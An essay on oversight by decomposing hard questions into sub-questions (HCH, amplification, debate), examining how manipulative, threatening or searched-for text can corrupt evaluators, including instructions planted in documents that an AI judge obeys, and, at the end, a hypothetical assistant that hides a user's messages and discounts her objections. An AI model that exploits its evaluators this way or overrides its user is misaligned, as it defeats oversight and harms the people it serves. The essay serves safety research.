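# Breaking hard questions into sub-questions for oversight when some questions are unsafe to ask

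## How a tree of sub-questions can answer a hard question

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether a model's design for a city's transit system is good, and waiting to find out takes a decade. In one family of proposals, someone breaks the hard question into easier ones, and breaks those up in turn, until a person can settle each remaining question in a few minutes. The answers to each set of sub-questions are then combined to answer the question they came from, all the way up to the original question.

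The questions form a *decomposition tree*, in which each question is a *node*. The original question is the *root*, and a question answered without further splitting is a *leaf*. The *evaluator* at a node is the human or AI that sees the question there and answers or judges it. Because human time is expensive, most designs replace the human at most nodes with a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the human would have answered.

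*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. An evaluator asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. No evaluator has to judge a whole transit system, but anyone who combines answers has to make value judgements, such as how much a cheaper line is worth if it runs late more often. Splitting the question can be inefficient and only has to help a little, because a procedure that does slightly better than a model alone can be used to train that model.

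### Counting primes by halves

*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, a wiki that hosted early writing on AI alignment, gives a cleaner example. The root question is how many primes fit in 100 binary digits. An evaluator who cannot count them asks how many begin with 0 and how many begin with 1, then adds the answers. Whoever gets the question about primes beginning with 1 asks how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11, and each of those questions is split in the same way.

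A small example is counting the primes below 64, which all fit in six binary digits. The evaluator at the root asks how many primes there are from 0 to 31 and from 32 to 63, then adds the answers, 11 and 7, to get 18. Splitting each half again gives four ranges of sixteen numbers, with 6, 5, 4 and 3 primes. After six splits, each question is about a single number, and the evaluator at that leaf only has to say whether it is prime.

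Now suppose one leaf goes wrong. The number 57 looks prime to many people but is 3 × 19. If the evaluator there answers "prime", the counts change like this:

| Range | Correct count | Count with 57 taken for a prime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 (root) | 18 | 19 |
| 0 to 31 | 11 | 11 |
| 32 to 63 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 to 31 | 5 | 5 |
| 32 to 47 | 4 | 4 |
| 48 to 63 | 3 | 4 |

All six evaluators above the bad leaf add correctly, yet the root answer is still wrong. An alert evaluator would reject a report of 30 primes among sixteen numbers, but a report of 4 looks as plausible as a report of 3. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of delegation, makes the same point about people. A mistake by the human at the top always spoils the answer, while a mistake in the middle spoils it if the people who use the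 result are not careful enough.

Despite this fragility, a tree of sub-questions can greatly extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition. A model that can call itself, with working space S for each call, can solve problems that need a number of steps exponential in S, whereas a model that must hold everything in one context needs a context as long as the computation. The theorem is about exact procedures, so it leaves open whether a question about transit can be split into pieces that a person can usefully answer.

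### HCH

Ought's taxonomy starts with a human worker who, working alone, can solve problems that take up to fifteen minutes. If the worker can also pass sub-questions to others, each of them has fifteen minutes and can delegate too. To compute 351 × 5019, the first worker might ask one worker for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the results. A limit on the total number of calls keeps the tree finite.

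Removing the budget gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defines it with a person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. The definition is deliberately circular, and nobody can build HCH. It is useful as a target because it specifies what a person would conclude with unlimited help from people who reason as that person does.

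Whether the target, HCH, deserves trust is a separate question. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) sees hope for HCH because it consists entirely of humans whose conduct the designers can influence. But he grants that those humans might, accidentally or deliberately, carry out a policy that nobody would endorse.

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a training method that approximates such a tree without building it. In *amplification*, a human expert H answers a question with the help of several copies of a model X. H poses sub-questions, the copies answer them, and H composes the final reply. *Distillation* then trains X to give that reply on its own, in one step. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

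At first X answers at random, so it gives H no help. When the task is to count the primes below 64, X first learns which single numbers are prime, since H can work that out alone. H can then ask X about two adjacent numbers and add the results, which teaches X to count the primes in pairs, then in groups of four, then eight. After six doublings, X can answer the question at the root of the tree. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, X ends up approximating an "exponentially large team" of copies of H. Each round of training uses only one step of decomposition, so the full tree is never built, and the trained model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

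To reduce the expert's workload, they also trained a predictor, H′, on records of which sub-questions H asked and how H combined the replies. They tested the method on five toy problems. One was to find where an element ends up after the same shuffle of 64 elements is repeated many times. To find an element's position after 32 shuffles, H can ask for its position after 16, then ask where 16 more shuffles would move an element from that position. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned nearly as fast with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

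H was a short program in these experiments, not a human. The paper acknowledges this and a second simplification that matters more here, which is that the researchers could write down a suitable range of training questions for shuffles in advance. X has to be good at every sub-question that comes up, so its training questions must cover them all. In realistic use, people would start with the questions they care about, and splitting those would generate others that nobody had listed. The shuffle example shows how this happens, because the second sub-question contains the answer to the first, though this is harmless with numbers from 1 to 64.

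*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used feedback from real people to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed rule cut each novel into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of summaries until one was left for the whole book. Human labellers wrote or compared summaries at sampled nodes of this tree without reading the book, and the model produced all the summaries beneath those nodes. Without the tree, each data point would have cost more than fifty times as much. After training on only the first ten or so passages and the summary that joins them, the model could handle the rest of the tree. About 5% of the summaries matched human ones in quality, and many left out important details. Because a fixed rule divided the text, every node held the same kind of question, so the study could not show how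 evaluators would handle an unexpected one.

Newer systems lack that protection because the model itself writes the sub-questions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model use code to examine a long prompt and call itself on pieces of it, so it can handle inputs more than ten times longer than it could otherwise read. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) introduced a way to train one shared model at every node of such a tree. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), rewarding a model for solved subtasks gives no information about whether they were the right subtasks to create.

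That gap has already harmed oversight by people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model split up the job of judging AI conversations and passed the uncertain parts to humans. Every item about deception came out wrong. The model had split up the subject matter of the conversation, so in one dataset people were asked about sources and motives but not about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version with 416 raters. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the AI got wrong on its own, which are the ones where human judgment is needed. I would not judge decomposition by this result, because on the largest dataset the model had pre-filled 96% of the subtasks and the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

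### One path down the tree

Debate uses the same tree but follows only one branch. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models argue before a human judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, 11 of them below 32. Her opponent, Bob, says the error is in the upper half. Alice must then split her count of 8 for that half into two smaller counts, and Bob again picks the half he disputes. After six rounds they are arguing about whether 57 is prime, which the judge can settle by dividing it by 3. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ this way would take a hundred rounds, while the full tree would have 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The judge still only has to add, subtract and test one number. Checking one path can replace checking the whole tree only because a capable opponent chose that path.

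### Defined, predicted and shown

The nodes of the tree exist in different ways, and these differences determine what a harmful question can do.

*Defined nodes* exist because the definition of the ideal answer mentions them. For 100-bit primes, there is one for every string of up to 100 binary digits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all. One sentence about splitting each question in two is enough to define them all. HCH has no limit on the number of defined nodes.

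*Predicted nodes* are those whose answers a model actually produces. Each answer takes computing time, so there are far fewer of them. Christiano imagines a system that answers 100,000 questions a day.

*Shown nodes* are those that a person reads and answers. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes how a system can work with very few of them. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it tosses a biased coin and consults the human with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Otherwise it acts on its prediction of what the human would have replied if the coin had come up the other way. In the same example, with 100,000 questions a day, this comes to one shown node a day. The number of shown nodes depends on how much evidence the predictor needs about the human, and a strong predictor needs little, however large the tree.

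A node that is defined but never visited can still cause errors at the root. There, the predictor has to predict what the human would answer after consulting it. If it would give an absurd count for primes beginning with 100100, and can predict that it would, then its prediction at the root includes that count, even though no one has asked about 100100 or corrected the error. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers the danger that a system may keep predicting badly in situations people rarely or never examine more fundamental than the danger that a few bad predictions could be catastrophic.

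So far, the only possible problem at a node has been a wrong answer. Prime counting has no questions that harm the person reading them, but a tree about persuasion, politics or the output of a capable AI might well contain questions whose text could mislead or manipulate the evaluator. What happens if some nodes contain questions that the evaluator should not be asked?

If a node with a manipulative question is shown, a real person reads it, and the reply becomes training data. If the node is only predicted, nobody reads it, but an accurate predictor will reproduce what the manipulated person would have said. Even if the node is neither shown nor predicted, its place in the tree's definition can corrupt the ideal answer that training aims at, so better prediction does not help. Choosing carefully which questions to show does not easily solve the problem either. *A scheme for safely handling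 a mixture of good and bad predictors* points out that under the natural rule of consulting the human wherever predictors disagree, a malicious predictor can disagree on purpose about a strange question that does harm once a human is asked it.

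## What makes a question unsafe to put to an evaluator

A question is *unsafe* for an evaluator if reading it makes that evaluator stop answering competently and in good faith. The same question may be harmless to another evaluator. The writer's intent doesn't matter, so an innocent question is unsafe if it happens to have this effect, and a failed attempt at manipulation doesn't count.

A question is unsafe if reading it can harm the evaluator, which is different from having a dangerous answer. An evaluator can safely read "How could a laboratory make this virus spread more easily?" and refuse to answer. A question about the capital of France may be unsafe if it comes with three pages of manipulative text, even though the answer is harmless. Controls on what leaves the tree help with dangerous answers but do little about unsafe questions, because an evaluator inside the tree has already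 read the question by the time those controls apply.

### Lapses, honest errors and attacks

Evaluators also give wrong answers to safe questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an essay from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, since a person may answer the same question differently on different days. If an evaluator is right nine times in ten, the errors are random lapses, and asking again and taking the majority answer corrects most of them. When lapses are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%.

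Now suppose the question is whether 57 is prime, and 70% of evaluators say yes. A majority vote of three evaluators will be wrong 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven will be wrong 92% of the time. Repetition makes this *systematic error* worse because the most likely answer is the wrong one. But the evaluators are honest, and anyone who suspects the error can avoid it by asking a different question, such as whether 3 divides 57.

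An *attack* is text that consistently breaks the evaluator, so asking more copies doesn't help. Suppose a question convinces its evaluator that the people running the tree must be stopped. Every copy that reads the question reaches the same conclusion, and each may then word its answers to mislead whoever asked. Only an evaluator who has not seen the attack will answer a different question honestly.

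Systematic error is by far the best documented of these failures. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of such error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research is full of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems could then produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no human or AI intended it.

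In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a model's mistakes when they know it is usually right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The participants stated their confidence, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about twenty minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always agreeing with the model.

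On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research, though less so than when it was right. One who backed a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Some of this is sensible, since finding no evidence against a source that is usually right is some reason to trust it more. But these searches were poor at finding such evidence. Experts who looked at the wrong answers judged that only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

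Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both people and chatbots working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the chatbot. They may have answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, which gives no oversight once the model knows more than they do. The main study used lay evaluators and simple aids, so stronger methods might do better. The findings are still a concern for a tree of sub-questions, where evaluators constantly receive answers from a source they have reason to trust.

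A one-sided argument for an answer adds to the problem by making people more likely to accept it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people exam problems too hard for them to solve, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw no argument, and 66.0% when the AI argued for its answer. Arguments on both sides returned acceptance to 57.3% and raised the rate of correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%. Each condition had only 25 people, so the exact figures may not hold up.

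Adding evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised human groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of pooling AI judges' answers significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When identical AI judges discussed a case, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. HCH consists of copies of one person, so it may lose most of what human groups gain from variety.

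### Arguments that convert their reader

The people in these experiments made honest mistakes. The literature on HCH also describes questions that could turn an evaluator against the task, and the most familiar are ideological arguments. Such arguments certainly exist, since political and religious movements have persuaded many people to abandon their old goals, take on demanding new ones and recruit others.

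But the texts we know of are mostly as long as a manifesto or a book, and they convert only a minority of readers. A carefully chosen evaluator who has been warned in advance and is working in a research frame of mind should be harder to convert than most. It is difficult to make a case for a whole world-view in 280 characters, the length of an old Twitter post, but nobody can show that it is impossible. A short message also may not need to make the whole case, since it could prompt the evaluator to ask a question whose answer continues the argument.

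Evaluators are supposed to be persuaded by good arguments, so persuasion alone is not a failure. An *unreasonably compelling argument* is one that convinces its reader without giving good grounds for the conclusion. If you learned in advance that you would hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, you might as well believe X now. This suggests a test: if a full description of how you came to be convinced would not persuade you in the same way, something went wrong in the evaluation. But an argument might convince you, and so might a description of how it convinced you, and a description of that, and so on. It is then unclear on what grounds anyone could call the argument unreasonable.

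Experiments on persuasion suggest how far ordinary text can move people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with an AI or a human, and measured their agreement with a given position on a scale of 0 to 100. AI moved them by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Of the people who initially opposed the position and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

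The same experiments suggest that a persuasive text doesn't have to be long. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, or about 1,900 in a conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of a human writer, it wrote about 350 words in a conversation, a cut of about four-fifths, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or less than a third. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

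In the conversations that the researchers followed up, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about oversight, because in a tree the evaluator answers within minutes of reading.

A text's influence also depends on how it reaches its reader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's views moved by 0.36 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue covertly, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation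 that mentioned basic income. An evaluator is more like the people in the open conversation, because an evaluator's job is to read the text it receives.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, although it had no instruction to persuade. This suggests that most of the effect comes from the content. But false content can also persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the AI that misled them as more informative. A later correction reversed the effect.

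These studies measure changes of opinion, mostly on matters where the participants had little at stake, and none shows anyone abandoning their goals after a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of trivia questions in which talking to an AI moved people's beliefs by 17 percentage points and talking to a human moved them by 9. Shifts of this size could easily decide a close judgement at a node, but they are weak evidence that a text could make a careful researcher start working against the people who asked the question.

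### Threats and broken intuitions

A threat can change how an evaluator acts without changing their values. Suppose an evaluator uses an automated theorem prover to check a formal model, and it returns a valid proof that unless they answer in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of them and torture those copies forever. The evaluator looks for a mistake and can't find one. Most people would comply, and being intelligent and level-headed wouldn't help if the proof was sound.

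Nobody has yet encountered a convincing argument of this kind, but that shows only that such arguments are uncommon among the questions people have explored. The case for their existence is that only one is needed somewhere among all possible questions. This is a weak reason to expect to encounter one, and it leaves open whether any proof about mathematics could establish what a real agent will do.

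A limit on message length would not necessarily stop a threat from spreading through a tree. The proof behind the demand might run to many pages, but the demand takes only a sentence, and the parent need not read the proof. If a copy of the evaluator reports having checked it, the parent has the same reason to believe that report as any other.

A threat might also work without being credible. People make some judgements in a few seconds and can't explain them any further, and a few of these intuitions may be badly unreliable. Someone considering a thought experiment about simulation and torture might panic and give an irrational answer, even though the argument is poor. A short question could be enough to trigger such a *broken intuition*, and a decomposition tree is hard to protect against it because the judgement has no smaller steps to hand to someone else.

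### Strings that only a search would find

The strangest candidates need not express an idea. One invented example is an evaluator who fails whenever they see the *magic phrase* "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, thinking of the phrase is enough, so an evaluator who has read as far as "not playing so" might guess the ending and fail. Nobody knows of a real magic phrase for humans. The closest known example is flashing lights, which can cause seizures in some people without conveying any message.

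The argument for the existence of magic phrases is that human brains did not evolve to be secure against every possible input, and people have read only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 characters, so it would be surprising if we had already come across the most powerful of them.

This establishes less than it seems to, because almost all those strings are gibberish, and a reader responds to most gibberish in much the same way. A huge number of strings may produce fairly few effects. If magic phrases exist, they could be very short, which makes them the hardest kind of unsafe question to exclude by limiting length.

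A language model acting as an evaluator receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one stream of text, so a document under review can contain instructions to the model, such as a short, plain sentence telling it to approve the document. If one copy of the model obeys, other copies probably will too. Carro and colleagues use the term *judge hacking* for the broader danger that AI systems will learn to exploit their judges' biases.

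### Patterns that repair themselves

Magic phrases matter mainly if something is searching for them. Critics of the focus on magic phrases argue that ordinary human thought is more likely to cause trouble, and they describe the problem using the idea of an *attractor* from dynamical systems. Here, an attractor is a set of messages such that an evaluator who receives one tends to send another from the same set. For instance, someone who receives very sad text might write sad questions to the evaluators below, who then write sad questions in turn.

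An attractor lasts only if errors in copying it tend to get corrected. If each evaluator has an even chance of passing on a pattern intact, the pattern survives ten steps about once in a thousand times. At 90% it survives about a third of the time, and at 99% about nine times in ten. A precise sequence of flashing lights that made people copy it out would be unlikely to last, because one small mistake would break it. A way of framing a problem is much more likely to last, because a reader who gets a slightly garbled version will restore it while trying to make sense of it. Other candidates are an argument that everyone should be working on something else, a joke too good not to share, and a seductive conspiracy theory.

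The two models suggest different precautions. Removing every string that could break an evaluator is almost impossible, but the evaluator probably won't encounter one unless an adversary is searching for them. Attractors can arise without an adversary, because human nature leads people to them. They may be easier to remove, since changing the instructions or message format can break the cycle. The writer who proposed threats and search strings as dangers to HCH accepted much of this, and agreed that rare destructive inputs matter less as long as nothing inside the tree is generating them.

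An evaluator caught in an attractor may be sincere. The usual result would then be a systematic error that spreads, with answers reflecting quirks of human psychology more than good reasoning. The question would be fully unsafe only if the pattern made evaluators give up on the task.

One reply is that human research has always faced this problem, because scientists also pass messages to one another and to their future selves. If attractors ruin HCH, they should ruin human research as well. The comparison is only partly fair, because a research community contains different people who can notice each other's fixed ideas, while HCH copies one person and limits communication to short written messages. An unproductive frame of mind at the root will therefore be present at every other node.

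### Evaluators who set the question aside

In practice, the "human" would be whatever process produced the training data, which is more likely to be a team of researchers with software, rules and outside advisers than the one person described so far. A team with good rules might resist an argument that would persuade one of its members. It also has weaknesses that a lone person lacks, such as a fault in the program that displays the questions.

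Even an evaluator with good values may not answer the question asked. Suppose an evaluator is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. An evaluator who cares about the world will reply "42". Nobody has manipulated them and they have made no mistake, but the reply is useless as an answer about France.

In less extreme cases, an evaluator may see that the people at the top have asked an unimportant question, and that another would be worth a thousand times as much to them. Or the evaluator may decide that there is too little time to persuade them honestly. Even someone who would never mislead anyone in ordinary life might do so as an evaluator, because the tree gives them far greater resources than they have ever had, just as they might act differently with a trillion dollars.

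This makes "in good faith" ambiguous, because it could mean good faith towards the task or towards the people the task is meant to serve. The two usually coincide. When they don't, a question can be unsafe because it contains something true and important, and checking the text for lies or manipulation would miss the danger.

Some supporters of HCH reply that they only want an obedient research assistant to help design a better system later. But the case for trusting HCH rests on its imitating a person, and people don't reliably obey when they see a strong reason to do something else. Telling the person to stick to the task might work for most questions, but it would not remove the motive to depart from it.

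### How common and how hard to find

Two measures of the danger from unsafe questions are the share of questions that are unsafe and the difficulty of finding one. The share sets an upper limit on the difficulty. If one question in a million is unsafe, anyone who can draw questions at random will find one after about a million attempts. Even when the share is tiny, unsafe questions may be easy to find, because a search need not be random.

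Suppose one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the 280-character strings is unsafe. There would be about 10³⁰⁰ unsafe strings, but a tree as large as the one for counting 100-bit primes would almost certainly never draw one at random. Now suppose an attacker can change one character at a time and see whether each change brings the evaluator closer to failing. In the easiest case, where each character can be settled separately, 27 attempts at each of 280 positions, or 7,560 in all, would be enough to find an unsafe string.

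Real readers will not be that easy to search, but an attacker can practise on an accurate predictor of the evaluator instead, trying any number of questions without anyone noticing. There is already evidence that optimisation makes text more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt by up to 27%.

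For this reason, the difficulty of finding an unsafe question is usually a more useful measure than the share of questions that are unsafe. If the effort needed to find one grows exponentially, then in practice nobody will, however many exist. The share is still useful when questions arise without anyone aiming at the evaluator's weaknesses, as with attractors, but it has to be measured over a particular set of questions. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the natural distribution of questions people ordinarily receive from the induced distribution of questions that trained systems send them. Unsafe questions might be common in the induced distribution even if they are vanishingly rare in the natural one.

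## How safety can be lost between a question and its sub-questions

One way to keep people away from unsafe questions is to consult them only about questions that come up in ordinary use. A scheme from February 2016 applies this idea to a set of models that predict how a person would answer. At least one of them is good, the rest may be malicious, and nobody knows which. Questions arrive one at a time. When the predictors with good records agree on an answer, the system gives it. When they disagree, the system asks a person, uses the reply and scores each predictor against it. A malicious predictor can force a consultation by disagreeing on purpose, but it can't choose the question, so it can get a harmful one asked only if one arrives. That should rarely happen if the rest of the system is sound.

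A critic objected that this protection doesn't extend to a tree of sub-questions. The answer at the root depends on what the predictors would output at a vast number of nodes, most of which never come up as questions in ordinary use. Checking the predictors there means choosing nodes to show to a person, and some of those nodes may be unsafe. The scheme's proposer asked in reply why anyone would want such a tree.

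### An unsafe node does harm even if nobody reads it

An accurate predictor reproduces the answer a manipulated person would give, so an unsafe question in the tree is a problem even if no real person ever sees it. If the tree is good enough to use, the argument goes, its questions are good enough to show to people, so showing people a sample of them adds no new danger.

The critic agreed and withdrew the complaint, but still thought the hierarchy made the problem subtler. The argument is only that *most* ways of asking an unsafe question inside a tree are unsafe. Rewording can help, since an evaluator whom a document would mislead might safely answer questions about a short description of it. The scheme's author also allowed for one exception, in which a computer program processes the answer and no person sees it.

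That exception matters because a tree of sub-questions can be safe to use but unsafe to sample. Suppose a thousand evaluators each read one letter to a newspaper and say whether it supports a new tax, and a program counts the answers. One letter is so manipulative that its reader gives the wrong answer. The count is still useful, because it is off by only one and nobody reads anything else from that evaluator. But sampling the tree could mean showing that letter to a real person, which would do harm. This is the situation the critic was worried about.

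If a person reads the thousand answers instead, and the evaluators can write what they like, the tree loses this protection, because an evaluator who has turned against the task can write something aimed at the reader. The argument therefore mostly holds for trees in which people read each other's answers. Nobody should build such a tree if it contains an unsafe node, but the root question may give no sign of one.

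### Inquiry that wanders

A reasonable line of inquiry can unintentionally lead to an unsafe question. Suppose the root question is how a city should word its vaccination leaflets. One evaluator asks why some parents refuse vaccines. The next asks which writings changed those parents' minds, and a third asks what makes the most effective one so convincing, with the full text attached. Each question is a sensible way to answer the one above it, but whoever answers the last one has to read a text chosen for its power to change minds. A careful evaluator would probably withstand an anti-vaccine pamphlet, but texts on other subjects may be more persuasive.

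People rarely encounter questions that turn them against their own goals, but a tree asks far more questions than a person does. Someone who considers 50 questions a day considers 730,000 in 40 years. If one in ten million were unsafe, that person would have a 7% chance of encountering one, while a tree with a billion nodes would contain about a hundred. At that rate, though, people worldwide would encounter tens of thousands of unsafe questions every day, so the rate in ordinary life is presumably much lower.

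The rate inside a tree may be higher because its questions are different. A model that learns to spot bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays may rely on the tint of those images and fail on another hospital's. People's good sense may similarly depend on features of the questions they are used to. If every question splits into ten, about nine-tenths of the questions are at the bottom of the tree, furthest from the one that someone deliberately chose. But splitting also tends to make questions simpler, which should make them safer, so it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

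There is some reason to expect safeguards to keep up with this kind of danger. They are designed to counter it, while ordinary inquiry exploits the evaluator's weaknesses only by accident, so extra computing power should strengthen the safeguards more than it increases the accidents. This argument is much weaker when part of the tree selects text for its effect on a reader.

### Searches that select for the wrong thing

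An evaluator may use a program to search through possible proofs, explanations or draft answers. The theorem prover in Section 2 returns a threat, but a search can also go wrong in a much more ordinary way.

Suppose an evaluator wants the best explanation of some data. A program generates a million candidates, scores them with a predictor of the evaluator's judgement, and displays the winner. On average, one candidate in a million has wording that would make the evaluator give it top marks whatever its merits. An evaluator who read one candidate at random would almost certainly not see such wording. But a set of a million has a 63% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and if it does, the program will display one. The search will therefore probably show the evaluator such wording, even though the evaluator asked only for a good explanation.

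The chance depends heavily on the size of the search. With a thousand candidates, it would be only 0.1%. People have also written few texts that reliably turn readers against their own goals, which offers some reassurance about human thinking. But that record is little evidence of what a computer might find by searching in ways that people can't.

Forbidding evaluators to run search programs would not remove this danger entirely. If a million evaluators each propose one explanation, and the evaluators above them pass on whichever they find most convincing, the group has done much the same search without a program.

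### Answers that become part of the next question

A safe question can still get an unsafe answer, which the evaluator who asked it has to read. For example, the answer to "What do members of this movement believe?" may include the movement's most persuasive argument, because that is the honest way to explain why people joined. The answer carries the argument up a level of the tree, where the evaluator may quote it in further sub-questions and so spread it to other branches.

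In some designs, including one for finding where predictors disagree, an evaluator can write two sub-questions at once. One evaluator answers the first, and another receives the second together with that answer. For example, the answer to the first might be an argument, and the second might be "Is this argument sound?" That wording is harmless, but the evaluator who receives it also reads the argument, which didn't exist when the sub-question was written. A check on the wording of sub-questions would therefore miss anything unsafe in the argument.

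Even if the designers examined the root question carefully and found nothing wrong with it, the root evaluator is at risk from reading reports that draw on the whole tree. A program that passes on only a number or a yes or no can block most of this material, but it also removes the explanation that might have exposed a mistake.

### Text that is harmless until someone processes it

An adversary outside the tree, such as a hostile AI system, might search for and find a message that looks innocent but leads an evaluator deep in the tree to write a harmful question. Evaluators could then receive the results of a dangerous search even if they all followed a strict rule against running one.

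For example, an evaluator who can't read a letter in a foreign language isn't affected by it, but asks someone else to translate it. The translation is then the first version that could influence a reader. Someone who checked the original without knowing the language would have found nothing.

The critic raised this objection with an HCH supporter who had imagined a world in which AI-assisted adversaries did not yet have access to the tree. HCH only had to withstand material it might come across in its own research. That assumption is reasonable for a group working alone with a library, but not for oversight, where the root question is often about something an AI system wrote. People want oversight because they don't know whether to trust the system, and if it is hostile, its text is in the tree from the start.

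The adversary needs to predict how the tree will process the message. That may be difficult if human evaluators split questions in their own way. It is easier if the evaluators are copies of a public model with published instructions, because the adversary can run the same model with the same instructions.

### What the builder can know in advance

The advice not to build a tree with unsafe questions in it is useful only if the builder can tell which trees contain them. This is easy for counting primes. Every question has the form "How many 100-bit primes begin with these digits?", so the builder knows that all of them are harmless without looking at any. When a fixed rule divides a novel for summarising, the builder knows what kind of question each node will hold but not what the passages will say. When evaluators write their own sub-questions, the builder may know nothing about a node except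 how it was generated.

No general method can tell whether a certain text will appear somewhere in a tree of unlimited size. Evaluators who can follow simple instructions can together carry out any computation, so such a method could also tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

A computer can, in principle, list every question in a finite tree by running the predictors at each node. A person who checks the list for unsafe questions will read them. A model could check it instead, but the same text might corrupt the model. In practice, the builder will have to rely on limits that rule out whole classes of dangerous text, or on estimates from a sample.

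The reply to the critic is therefore right about which trees are worth using, but it doesn't help anyone recognise them. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's replies tend to settle one objection in a way that would make other difficulties worse, and that no concrete set-up seems to make the whole scheme work at once. The complaint applies here too. A builder could keep the tree away from unfamiliar subjects, forbid searches and refuse all text from outside, but the tree might then be unable to evaluate an AI's work, which was the reason for building it. A good compromise may still exist, but it is fair to ask the scheme's supporters to describe one.

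### Safe questions with an unsafe result

The nodes of a tree can each be safe and still combine to produce a harmful result, just as someone can assemble a harmful request from pieces that each look innocent.

One form of this problem concerns *corrigibility*, the willingness of an agent to be honest with the people it works for, follow their instructions and help them notice and correct its mistakes. A group can lack this quality even if every member has it. Suppose an evaluator has to decide how an AI assistant should help a user, and asks two sub-questions:

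- What does the user want?
- What behaviour is best according to those values?

Neither question looks unsafe by itself. Suppose the user asks for help organising her week. The first evaluator studies her messages and reports that she wants to finish her book, sleep more and see her children. The second receives this list and looks for the behaviour that best achieves those goals. That might include declining invitations on her behalf, hiding distracting messages and making the plan hard to change, because changes would delay the book. The list doesn't mention her friends, so the plan leaves no time for them. If she objects, her objection counts only if acting on it would help achieve the listed goals.

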